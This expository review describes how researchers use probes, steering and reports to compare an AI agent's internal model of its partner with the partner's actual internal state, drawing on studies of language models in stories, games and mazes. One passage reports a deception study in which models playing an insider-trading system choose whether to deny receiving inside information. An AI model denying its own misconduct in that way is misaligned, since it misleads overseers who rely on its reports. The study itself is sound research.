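# Checking an AI agent's model of its partner against the partner's actual internal state

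## What is compared with what

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or making offers. When two agents share a task, each does better if it can work out what the other knows, wants and will do next. Whatever an agent represents about these things is its *partner model*. Psychologists study the same ability in people under the name theory of mind, and most tests of it in language models ask the model questions and grade the answers. Because an artificial agent is a neural network, researchers can also record the numbers it computes as it runs. With two such agents, they can decode what one represents about the other, decode what the other actually represents, and compare the two.

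The *observer* is the agent whose partner model is being tested. The *partner* is the agent that this model describes. Most pairs can swap these roles, so one interaction can yield two comparisons.

### A key and two drawers

Suppose a key is in the left drawer of a desk. The partner gives the right drawer a probability of 0.8, perhaps because the key used to be there and the partner didn't see it being moved. In the observer's model of the partner, that probability is 0.3. When someone asks the partner where the key is, it says "left".

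The two numbers are beliefs of different orders. The partner's 0.8 is a *first-order belief*, a belief about the world. The observer's 0.3 is a *second-order belief*, a belief about another agent's belief. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out what follows from this: if a first-order belief is false, a correct second-order belief has to predict the false belief. An ideal observer would therefore put the partner at 0.8 while knowing perfectly well that the key is on the left. (Conventions differ. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts from zero, so that a belief about the world is zeroth-order and everything else moves down by one.)

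How good is the observer's partner model? It depends on the target.

| Target | Its value in the case | The observer's model (0.3 right, 0.7 left) |
|---|---|---|
| True state of the world | Key in the left drawer | Agrees |
| Partner's verbal report | "Left" | Agrees |
| Partner's internal state | 0.8 on the right drawer | Off by 0.5, and favours the wrong drawer |
| Partner's next action | Still open | Correct if the partner opens the left drawer, wrong if it opens the right |

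Agreement with the world is the most misleading of these. The partner is mistaken, so an accurate model of it must point to the wrong drawer. An observer can also reach the true answer by *projection*, filling in the partner's state with its own. If the observer gives the right drawer 0.3, copying that number into its partner model takes no insight into the partner. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly this affects a language model. The model read the finished transcript of a negotiation over five issues, received a private payoff sheet of its own, and was asked which issue mattered most to one of the negotiators. It named the right issue 66.6% of the time when the sheet matched that negotiator's real preferences, and 51.6% of the time when the sheet was inverted and the transcript was the same. Tests of partner models therefore need *divergent trials*,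 in which the truth, the observer's belief and the partner's belief are not all the same.

Scoring against the verbal report has a long history in research on people. The psychologist Kenny writes it as A(B) = B(B), A's view of B against B's view of B, and notes that accuracy research has traditionally treated the self-perception as the truth. Li and colleagues applied this to their negotiations. They put a model in one negotiator's seat and asked it what the other side believed the negotiator's top priority was. The answers matched the other side's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that reported belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that the agents follow the conversation much better than the mind behind it, which may be a little too strong. The same answers also matched the negotiator's true priority 68.8% of the time, a difference within the noise, so the model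 may partly have assumed that its priorities were obvious. The comparison is also between two verbal reports, which, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, may diverge from whatever drove the agents' moves.

The partner's next action is easy to observe, and the joint result depends on it. But a belief alone does not determine an action. Suppose the partner gives the right drawer a probability of 0.8, while the observer wrongly thinks the partner favors the left one and predicts it will open that. The partner will probably open the right drawer, which would count against the observer. But it might open the left one for some unrelated reason, and the observer would then get credit for a prediction based on a false picture of the partner.

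Language models can act against what they represent, and an observer can recognise a partner's mental state yet fail to predict the resulting behaviour. A single score for "understanding the partner" would hide both failures. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text-based maze with a key and a locked door. They describe three moves in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the chosen direction, and chose it anyway. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on short stories in which somebody lacks a piece of information. The model recognised the character's mental state in 99.4% of cases but predicted the resulting behaviour in only 28.9%. Guessing would have scored about 50% on these two-option questions,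 so the model seems to have erred in a consistent direction. Reminding it of the mental state raised behaviour prediction to 63.2%.

### Reading an internal state

The remaining target, the partner's 0.8, is not visible from outside. A neural network turns input into output through a series of layers, each producing a long vector of numbers. These vectors are called *activations*, or hidden states. In a language model, every layer produces one vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

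A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read one named variable from the activations, while they leave the network itself unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear kind, which is still the usual choice. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives its general form:

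$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

Here *h* is the activation vector at some layer, *W* and *b* are the weights and offset fitted in training, and *g* converts the result into the required form, such as a probability. For the drawer case, researchers would run the partner through many episodes with the key in different places, fit *W* and *b* on some of them, and test the probe on the others. In a new episode, the probe then returns a number like 0.8.

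The probe is kept simple because a large, flexible one could work out the answer itself from raw information in the activations, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, checked for this in models playing games with hidden information by training an equally simple predictor directly on the facts in the prompt. This predictor came close to the probes at estimating the opponent's fixed strategy, which takes little more than counting past moves. It stayed near chance on two harder quantities, so for those, at least, the probe was detecting an inference the model had already made.

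In the same study, the researchers also asked the models to state the variables that the probes were reading. The probes were more accurate than the verbal answers in four of five cases. In the fifth, a secret word, the researchers had to use a different, cruder readout. So it is not unusual for a partner's internal state and verbal report to disagree, although in the drawer case the report is true.

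Sobotka and colleagues train their linear probes to predict the true state of the game, so they use "belief" to mean the most accurate estimate that such a probe can extract at the moment of choice. This need not be a belief in the psychologist's or philosopher's sense. A probe may also read information that the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation touches. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

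### Recording both agents

The comparison needs activations from both the observer and the partner, so researchers can make it only with models whose internals they can access. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface do not release its hidden states. Sobotka and colleagues give this as their reason for using downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families. If one agent in a pair is closed, researchers can observe only its words and actions.

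The recordings also have to come from matched moments. Suppose the partner finds a note saying the key has moved, and its 0.8 drops sharply. A researcher who compares the observer's reading from before the note with the partner's reading from after it will find an error the observer never made. Timing matters even within a single decision. In the maze study, Okcu and colleagues could read the agent's exact position, one of 39 cells, with 34.8% accuracy just before the model began to reason but only 13.1% at the end of its reasoning.

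Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* that the hidden states of both partners can be recorded. They had pairs of models role-play 450 social scenarios, such as haggling over a television, in which each model kept its goals private. At every turn they stored both models' hidden states from all layers, each taken at the last token before that model began its reply. These recordings are as close to simultaneous as turn-taking allows, although the second speaker has already read the first speaker's latest message. The researchers used the recordings to predict one model's activations from the other's. They did not decode beliefs, so they did not test whether either model was right about its partner.

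### The five steps, and who has done which

Once the recordings are made, the comparison takes five steps: reading the observer's model of its partner, reading the partner's actual internal state, putting both readings in the same terms, scoring the difference, and relating that difference to how well the two agents did together. Most published studies cover one or two of these steps, and none seems to carry out all five with probes on two separate language models.

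Reading the observer's activations is the best-developed step. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others. Probes on many of the model's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) could identify what was really in the pitcher. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at identifying what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. The correct label for Noor's belief comes from the logic of the story, because Noor is a fictional character with no activations to check it against.

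Other studies replace the character with a system that acts. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) looks for information about the partner in agents that learned from reward alone, with nothing in their design to encourage partner models. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving networks for predictions about surrounding vehicles as well as for their own plans. The clearest readings come from *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small transformer to predict the joint behaviour of two simple automata that respond to each other. The transformer kept a separate, linearly readable belief about each automaton. These beliefs almost perfectly matched those an ideal Bayesian reasoner would form from the same history (R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). This is a strict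 standard, but it is calculated rather than read from the automata, and the transformer only observed them without taking part in the interaction.

This first step can go wrong if the probe picks up a belief of the wrong order. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, a small part of the activations that controlled first-order belief also controlled second-order belief, at 0.90 of the full range. The result is from one model so far, but if the two orders share storage in other models too, a probe for the observer's view of the partner could easily make this error. In the drawer case, it might return the observer's own estimate of where the key is, and only a divergent trial would expose the error.

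The partner's internal state can be read by applying the same technique to the partner's network. Okcu and colleagues use the technique to read an agent's own position, key and door from its network, in a maze with no other agents.

The third step is harder than it looks in the drawer case. Two networks that learned separately share no coordinates, so the hundredth number in one model's activations doesn't correspond to the hundredth in the other's. The simplest way round this is to have both probes estimate the same quantity, here the probability that the partner gives to the right drawer, so that 0.3 and 0.8 are on the same scale. This works only if both probes are reliable. A badly fitted probe could return 0.3 for an observer that represents 0.8.

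Researchers can score a single episode by subtraction, which gives a gap of 0.5 here. Over many episodes, they would use a scoring rule for probabilities, which also shows whether the observer is overconfident.

In the last step, each agent may open one drawer, and both are paid if either finds the key. They are certain to find it if they open different drawers. The observer expects the partner to open the left drawer, so it opens the right one. The partner, whose actual value is 0.8, also opens the right drawer, and neither finds the key. This is *miscoordination*, a joint outcome worse than one the agents could have reached, because their actions do not fit together. An observer that had correctly estimated the partner's value at 0.8 would have opened the left drawer.

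The similarity of two networks doesn't show whether either has an accurate model of the other. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, measured similarity for 276 pairs of models by giving both models in a pair the same texts and comparing the geometry of their activations. They computed it independently of anything the models did together, so it doesn't reflect what each model knows in a given episode. Two copies of one model are as similar as networks can be, but if only one copy saw the key move and each assumes the other shares its beliefs, both are wrong about each other.

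The work that comes closest to directly checking one network against another uses small game-playing agents, not language models. Oguntola and colleagues gave each agent a dedicated layer for beliefs about the game and had it predict the contents of the other agents' belief layers. The prediction target is the second network's own state, as the full comparison requires. But the researchers had put the beliefs in a labelled layer and trained that layer on the true state of the game, so they didn't need a probe to find them. They also used the prediction score as a reward during training rather than as a test of the finished agents.

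## Reading what an agent represents about its partner

An ordinary network has no labelled belief layer like the one Oguntola and colleagues built. If it represents its partner at all, the information is somewhere among the thousands of numbers it computes for each token, and researchers have to train a probe to find it.

### Building the probe

In the simplest game that Sobotka and colleagues used, a language model and an opponent each repeatedly choose A or B. The opponent is a small program that plays A with a fixed probability. The model can see the payoffs and all past moves, but not that probability. The language model is the observer, and the opponent, although a rival, serves as the partner.

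The researchers first choose a variable, here the opponent's probability of playing A, which should be something the observer can use. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) cooked soup alongside partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served. Probes recovered the partner's speeds most accurately from networks that had trained with many partners and could decide which job the partner did. Without that control, the probes did much worse, even worse than on a network that had trained with only one partner.

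Every game then needs a label, the correct value of the variable. Sobotka and colleagues drew the opponent's probability at random, so they knew it exactly. But this label describes the partner, while the researchers want to read the observer's model of the partner, for which they have no label. Training therefore pushes the probe towards the partner's true value. If the probe is wrong about a new game, either the observer has misjudged the partner or the probe has misread the observer, and researchers can't tell which from the probe's output alone.

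The training set, like the test set, should include trials in which the observer and its partner hold different beliefs. In the drawer case, suppose the partner is right about the key in every training episode. A probe for the partner's belief could then reach a perfect score by reading the observer's own belief about the key, and it would fail whenever the two beliefs differ.

Sobotka and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move, because anything that affects the choice has to reach that point. They tried every tenth layer in the two larger models and every fifth in the smallest, and kept the layer that worked best on a validation set. For Llama 3.1 70B, layer 10 worked best for the opponent's strategy and layer 20 for an opponent's card in poker.

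They had 4,000 of these games. They fitted the probe on 65%, used 15% to choose the layer and other settings, and tested it on the remaining 20%. They measured the error as total variation distance, which with two actions is the gap between the estimated and true probability of either action. If an opponent plays A 80% of the time, an estimate of 0.6 is off by 0.2. For comparison, they also scored a random guess and a constant guess at the average.

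Another check is to probe the observer at the start of an episode, before it has any information about its partner. A probe that succeeds then must be picking up something else. In the cooking study, probes at the first step did no better than a baseline trained on random data, and they improved as the network observed its partner working. The 46 partners shared the same underlying policies, separate from the observer's network, and differed only in how fast they acted.

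### Characters in a text

The early work on language models used stories. In the barista example, Zhu and colleagues could decode what Noor believed separately from what was in the pitcher. Noor either saw the swap or didn't, and each story was followed by a statement that the pitcher held either oat milk or almond milk. The statement could be true or false, and Noor could believe it or not, in all four combinations, so a probe could not decode Noor's belief just by detecting whether the statement was true, or vice versa.

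They then tested whether the model used what the probes had found. To do this they used *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model answers questions. They steered the attention heads whose probes were most accurate, in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The table gives the share of correct answers when the character's belief was true and when it was false, and the share of scenarios in which the model got both versions right.

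| Direction added | Mistral: true | Mistral: false | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true | DeepSeek: false | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
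| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Steering along the direction used to read the character's belief had almost no effect on the answers. Steering along the direction that separates the character's belief from the truth did change them, and in Mistral it nearly doubled the share of scenarios with both versions right. In DeepSeek, it raised accuracy on false beliefs by 27 points, but accuracy on true beliefs fell and the share with both right hardly changed. The steering seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to treat any character as mistaken, rather than better at identifying which characters are.

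Directions found on one task had some effect on others. When Zhu and colleagues took the last direction from questions about belief and applied it to questions about what the character would do next, Mistral's accuracy in the false-belief cases rose from 0.30 to 0.40.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that representations of belief are more reliable in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. It also reports that representations of other people's beliefs shift with changes of wording that shouldn't matter, while representations of the true state are steadier. This makes it harder to probe a live exchange, where no two prompts have the same wording. Probing has also worked on models that take video. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues gave video-language models short films of two figures moving between rooms, where a closed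 door blocks the view. They found many attention heads from which a linear probe could read whether a statement fitted one figure's perspective.

A probe shows that a belief is readable at some point in the network, but not how the network computed it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out much of how Llama-3-70B does this. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. They then ask the model what Carla believes her container holds.

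The model tags each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance. It copies the tags of Carla and her container to the position of the word "coffee", where they serve as an address. To answer the question, the model forms the same two tags at the end of the prompt, matches them against the address, and retrieves the drink's tag, "second". It then uses that tag in another match to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a *lookback*. The model does not appear to store "Carla believes coffee" as a unit.

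Their evidence comes from copying activations between runs of the model on two stories. The second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the correct answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied the final token's activations from that run into the original one at a layer after 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea". When they copied them at layers 34 to 52, it changed to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both. At those layers, the activations must therefore have carried the drink's position, "first", and not yet the word "tea". The effect was consistent over 80 cases, all of which the model answered correctly when nothing was copied.

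This means that a probe's success can depend on which variable it targets. At layer 45, the final token doesn't yet hold the word for the drink, but a probe for the drink's position would probably succeed. The model also keeps the pieces of information that make up Carla's belief separate until a question requires them, and in a joint task nobody asks what the partner believes. A model could therefore answer questions about its partner well and still have no assembled partner model when it acts.

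If the story includes a statement that one character can see the other, the model performs another lookback to retrieve what the observed character did. This is about as close as the stories come to an observer revising its model of a partner. But Noor, Bob and Carla exist only in the text, so they do not respond to anything the model does, and misjudging them has no consequences for the model.

### Opponents who act

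Sobotka and colleagues studied players that do have something at stake. The models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b played three kinds of game in which the best move depends on something hidden.

| Game | What the researchers decoded | Other players | Trials (used for testing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated two-action games | The opponent's strategy; the game's equilibrium | A program with fixed probabilities | 4,000 (800) |
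| Generalized Kuhn Poker, with 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting | An opponent's card | Two language models | 2,000 (400) |
| The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know the secret word and has to bluff | Who the chameleon is; the secret word | Three language models | 1,168 (about 230) |

The equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It follows from the payoffs and doesn't depend on the particular opponent. The other four variables concern hidden facts about the other players or what they know. In poker and The Chameleon, those players are also language models, but the labels are facts of the game, such as the card an opponent holds, and nobody decoded what the opponents represented.

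The internal readings beat both simple baselines on all five variables, while some of the model's own answers were barely better than a constant guess. Asking the model worked better than reading its activations only for the secret word. The possible words change from game to game, so there is no fixed set of labels on which to train a probe. The researchers instead measured how closely the activations lined up with the model's internal vector for each candidate word.

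The comparison between the probes and the model's answers is slightly uneven, because the probes were trained on labelled games and the model answered without such training. Part of the probes' lead may reflect what they learned about typical opponents in these games. The lead persisted under new action labels, a reordered prompt, and a retelling of the two-action games as decisions by a chief executive.

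Probe accuracy fell when the model had to combine several inferences. In one version, the opponent was one of two types, and the prompt gave each type's probabilities. Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy dropped below 65% when each type had separate strategies for red and blue rounds. It stayed low, and in some cases approached chance, when the types differed only in their payoffs and the model first had to work out how each would play.

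The larger models played best in that last version, even though the opponent's type was hardest to decode there. With the payoffs in the prompt, Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94% of the time and Qwen 86%. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have chosen actions directly from the past moves, without first inferring the opponent's type. If so, playing well against a partner doesn't prove that an agent has a model of that partner.

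They also followed how the decoded beliefs changed from round to round. Suppose the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds in favour of the second type should grow by a factor of 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. In general, Bayes' rule requires

$$\frac{O_t}{O_{t-1}}=\frac{P(m\mid H_2)}{P(m\mid H_1)}$$

where *O* stands for the odds that the observer gives the second hypothesis over the first, before and after round *t*, and each *P* is the probability of the opponent's actual move *m* if that hypothesis is true. The researchers computed the left side from the probe's output, took the logarithm of both sides and correlated the two over many games. For the decoded beliefs, this correlation started high and fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action games, and by the third turn of the other two. Llama's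 early updates in the two-action games were about the right size. Later ones were too small, so the model was still moving in the right direction but paying less and less attention to new evidence. An observer like this would be slow to notice that a long-standing partner had changed. Verbal answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they reply, showed the same decline at a slower pace.

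For poker, the right side of the equation needs the probability of a bet given each possible card, which the rules of the game don't specify. Sobotka and colleagues got it by telling the opposing model that it held each card in turn and recording how likely it then was to make the same move. This scores the observer's updates against how the opposing model would actually have behaved, though it uses only that model's outputs.

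### The model's inference or the probe's

Sobotka and colleagues trained a simple predictor, the raw-observation baseline, on the facts in the prompt to help distinguish what the model infers from what the probe infers. The baseline received past moves and payoffs, the payoff table, the round number and, where relevant, the descriptions of the two types. It stayed at chance only on the equilibrium and the opponent's type, neither of which can be calculated as a fixed weighted sum of those facts. The claim that Llama forms a belief about its opponent is therefore better supported for the type than for the strategy.

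Researchers can also vary the size of the probe. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded upcoming moves from gpt-oss-20b as it navigated a grid. A one-layer probe read the next of four possible moves with 45.5% accuracy before the model reasoned and 50.6% afterwards, and larger probes did not consistently do better. Only sequences of several moves needed a larger probe, which makes it harder to rule out that the probe is working out some of the route itself. Sobotka and colleagues also tried a larger probe on the opponent's type. Its accuracy fell in the same way as the inferences accumulated, so the drop is not just a limit of linear probes.

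In some cases, no probe can show which of two quantities a model represents. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) fed language models sequences from 40 random processes with hidden states and probed for the belief that an ideal observer would hold about the current state. The probes beat controls with shuffled and random beliefs. A harder control tested whether they were merely reading the model's prediction of the next token. In one of the processes, the belief and the next-token prediction are linear transformations of each other, so a linear probe that can read one can always read the other. The same problem arises with partner models. If a partner in the training data always opens the drawer it believes holds the key, a probe for its belief and a probe for its next action will learn the same thing, and researchers can't tell which the observer represents.

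### Present or used

Even a sound reading may recover information that the observer doesn't use when choosing. Sobotka and colleagues first measured how much a model could gain by using it. In 1,000 two-action games, they computed the best response to the decoded estimate of the opponent's strategy and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The best response did better in about 95% of games. For Llama, it achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random choice to optimal play.

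That gap is large, but it may not mean that the models failed to act on a belief. The calculation uses the opponent's strategy, the one variable that the raw-observation baseline could estimate almost as well as the probe. A player who counted the opponent's moves and responded to the count would probably have collected most of the same gain. So the models made poor use of the available evidence, whether or not they had formed a belief from it. Part of the failure was just that Llama favoured the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but gave B much less when B was best. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter and not its place in the list.

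The gap is narrower in stronger models. GPT-5.4 mini's activations are not accessible, so the researchers used its stated beliefs instead. A best response to those beliefs raised its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games.

To test whether the models used the decoded information, Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's weights to the activations to push the model towards a different belief about its opponent. They then checked whether its choices moved closer to those it made when that belief was true. In the two-action games, the choices moved closer in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. The rate was about chance for gpt-oss-20b in poker. It was also about chance in The Chameleon, where the researchers had no trained probe to steer with. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but it did not reliably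 raise their payoffs.

Cao (2026), in *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)*, found the same split between reading and steering in a much smaller experiment with two agents trained on a nine-by-seven grid. Each agent had a private goal at the end of one of three corridors, and both received a penalty if they collided. Cao trained a linear probe to read from one agent's memory which corridor the other was heading for. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.344 at the start, about what guessing among three corridors would give, to 0.903 by the fifth step.

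Cao then injected the probe's direction into the agent's memory during an episode. The probabilities of the agent's next move shifted slightly, but the shift was larger than that from a random direction only for the right-hand corridor, where it was 1.35 times as large. The agent's route did not change. The score of 0.903 shows, as Cao says, that the memory contains recoverable information about the partner's intent, but that information may be quite shallow. By the fifth step, the partner's position on the grid may already reveal its corridor. The post does not compare the probe with a baseline trained on positions alone, which would show whether the agent had inferred anything.

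The two agents also shared one set of weights, which Cao calls a "massive confound". Chance performance at the first step suggests that the partner's goal did not leak through the shared network. It is harder to rule out projection, in which an agent predicts its partner's goal from where it would go itself in the partner's place. The prediction would be right because both agents run on the same network. Such an agent could appear to model its partner well but fail with a different one. The cooking study avoids this problem by using partners whose networks are separate from the observer's, though its probes measured how fast the partners worked, not what they intended.

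How much weight should the failed injections carry? Probably not a great deal, because the direction that best detects something may be a poor one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without some concept, and Σ describes how much activations vary within each group for other reasons. A small λ gives a good detector because the formula then avoids noisy directions, and as λ grows the result approaches Δμ. In three language models, the best detectors of whether a statement was true had only 21–64% of the steering effect of Δμ, at equal disturbance to unrelated text. For positive against negative sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as Δμ, though an intermediate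 direction did better than either. Neither concept is a belief about a partner, but the same problem could affect any experiment that steers with a probe's weights, as Sobotka and colleagues and Cao both did. A network may use its partner model along a direction that their probes did not find.

Prakash and colleagues copied activations between runs, which does not require choosing a direction. However, this method copies every other difference between the two runs along with the belief. The reversed drink stories addressed this problem because each candidate explanation predicted a different answer. An equivalent test with a live partner would need pairs of games that differ only in the evidence about what the partner knows or wants.

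## Establishing the partner's actual internal state

To score the observer's model of its partner, researchers need to know what the partner believes, wants or intends at that moment. The drawer case gave this reference value as 0.8. In an experiment, researchers can assign the partner a state, probe its activations, read the reasoning it writes, ask it, or wait to see what it does. These methods often give different results, even for a single agent.

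*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to make choices on behalf of fictional characters. For example, it chose a washing machine for Gregor Samsa, who gave fixed weights to noise, price and three other attributes. The weights were random, so the model could not guess them from common sense, and the training data never stated them. This gave three sets of weights for each character: those trained into the model, those inferred from its choices, and those it reported in a separate conversation. Early in training, the inferred weights correlated at 0.82 with the trained weights but only at about 0.25 with the reported ones. Later, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. An observer that had perfectly inferred the early model's weights from its choices would therefore have scored poorly if checked against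 the model's reports.

### Assigning a state

In many studies, the researchers assign the partner a state in its prompt, such as a payoff sheet or a playing card. They know exactly what they assigned, and they can make it differ from the observer's. However, the partner may not represent what its prompt contains, or may not act on it.

Facts given to the partner seem safer to treat as part of its actual internal state than goals given to it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which of ten options was their secret choice. When questioned later, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

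A goal stated in the prompt was less dependable. The models played Alpha, a trading system that had traded on a tip about a merger and then had to say whether it had received inside information. In some runs, the prompt gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns. An agent pursuing that objective should be more inclined to deny when denial protects the profit and less inclined when denial forfeits it. With positively worded questions, the objective raised Gemma's preference for denial by 12 percentage points when denial protected the profit, but also by 3 points when denial forfeited it. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The objective therefore changed what the models did, but they did not behave like agents pursuing it. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had represented the payoffs fell below standard. Those results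 are also a reason for caution about using a payoff table as the reference value.

If researchers score an observer against a goal they assigned to the partner, they may mark the observer wrong for noticing that the partner isn't pursuing that goal. It is safer to use the assigned state as a label for training a probe on the partner's activations, then check that changing the state also changes the partner's behaviour.

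### Probes, reports and the belief-action gap

The maze study by Okcu and colleagues is the most direct comparison of an agent's activations, reports and actions. At each step, gpt-oss-20b was shown the whole grid and told whether it was carrying the key. It then reasoned in writing and chose one of four moves. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. They trained one set of probes on the last three tokens before the reasoning and another on the last three before the move. They tested both sets on maze states absent from the training set.

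| What the probe read | Accuracy before reasoning | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent had the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door was open | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Exact position (chance is 2.6%) | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost track of the maze, since everything the probes looked for was still in the prompt. By the end of the model's reasoning, the last few tokens may encode little more than its next move. The readings also include the probes' errors, which researchers have to correct for when they score the two sides.

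Okcu and colleagues then asked the model, for 15 states in the same mazes, whether the neighbouring cell in each direction was a wall. The model's answers were right every time, while probes on the original activations were right in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the direction and the moment. By contrast, Sobotka and colleagues had found that probes were more accurate than verbal answers in most of their games.

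A reference value has to capture what the partner represented when it acted, including its mistakes, so the better score doesn't make the reports a better reference value. The researchers asked their questions in separate runs, with the grid in view, so the model could look again and find a wall it had not taken into account when it moved. Reports also vary with how researchers collect them. In 33 states chosen to study failures, the model's answers about whether the key was in an adjacent cell were 67.4% accurate when it always produced the most likely token, and 97.0% accurate when the researchers took the most common of ten sampled answers.

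To measure how well a move fitted the decoded belief, Okcu and colleagues defined the *belief-action gap*:

$$R=\max_{a'}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here *q* is the decoded belief about which state *s* the agent is in, *T(s,a)* is the state that action *a* leads to, and *g* is the value the agent places on a state. The gap is the expected value the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its own belief. In the drawer case, suppose finding the key has a value of 1. A partner that believes the key is in the right drawer with probability 0.8 expects a value of 0.8 from opening that drawer and 0.2 from opening the left one. If it opens the right drawer, its gap is 0, even though the key isn't there. If it opens the left drawer and finds the key, its gap is 0.6.

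The values *g* are not observable, so the researchers inferred them from the agent's choices with inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the values that make those choices most likely. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The decoded beliefs also became vaguer, with their entropy, a measure of how widely a belief is spread over the possible states, rising from 1.494 to 2.085. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the moves into line with the beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

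The size of that effect is uncertain. The inferred values predicted only 45.2% of unseen moves after reasoning and 29.2% before it, with four moves to choose from, so part of the gap may come from a poor estimate of what the agent wanted. Part of the fall may also be arithmetic, because the expected values of the four moves tend to lie closer together when a belief is spread over many cells, which leaves less room for a gap.

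### Waiting for the action

A gap above zero means the partner's action is an unreliable guide to its belief. The action may also be a poor guide to the partner's intention a moment earlier. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. Scoring an observer's prediction against the eventual move could therefore count it as an error even if it matched the partner's preference at the moment of the recording.

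Chance can also make the partner's action differ from its preference. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a sampling rule then picks one. Shkolnikov gave the models a factual record and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The models sometimes gave the false answer even when they had assigned the true one a higher probability. In states where the sampling rule could pick the false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false. When researchers can access the partner's probabilities over its possible actions, those probabilities are a better reference value than the single action it took.

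### Reading the partner's reasoning

Many current models reason in writing before they act, and this text can show a partner's plans without a probe. The text also influences which move the model chooses. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from a second decision that had ended in a different move. On average, the model then gave the second decision's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the first decision's move a probability of 0.13 to 0.17.

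But the written reasoning can lag behind the choice. In 753 decisions, the reasoning contained an explicit final choice. The model's forced choice had settled before that statement in about 99.9% of them, with a median lead of 523 tokens. A researcher who dates the partner's intention from its written reasoning will therefore usually date it too late.

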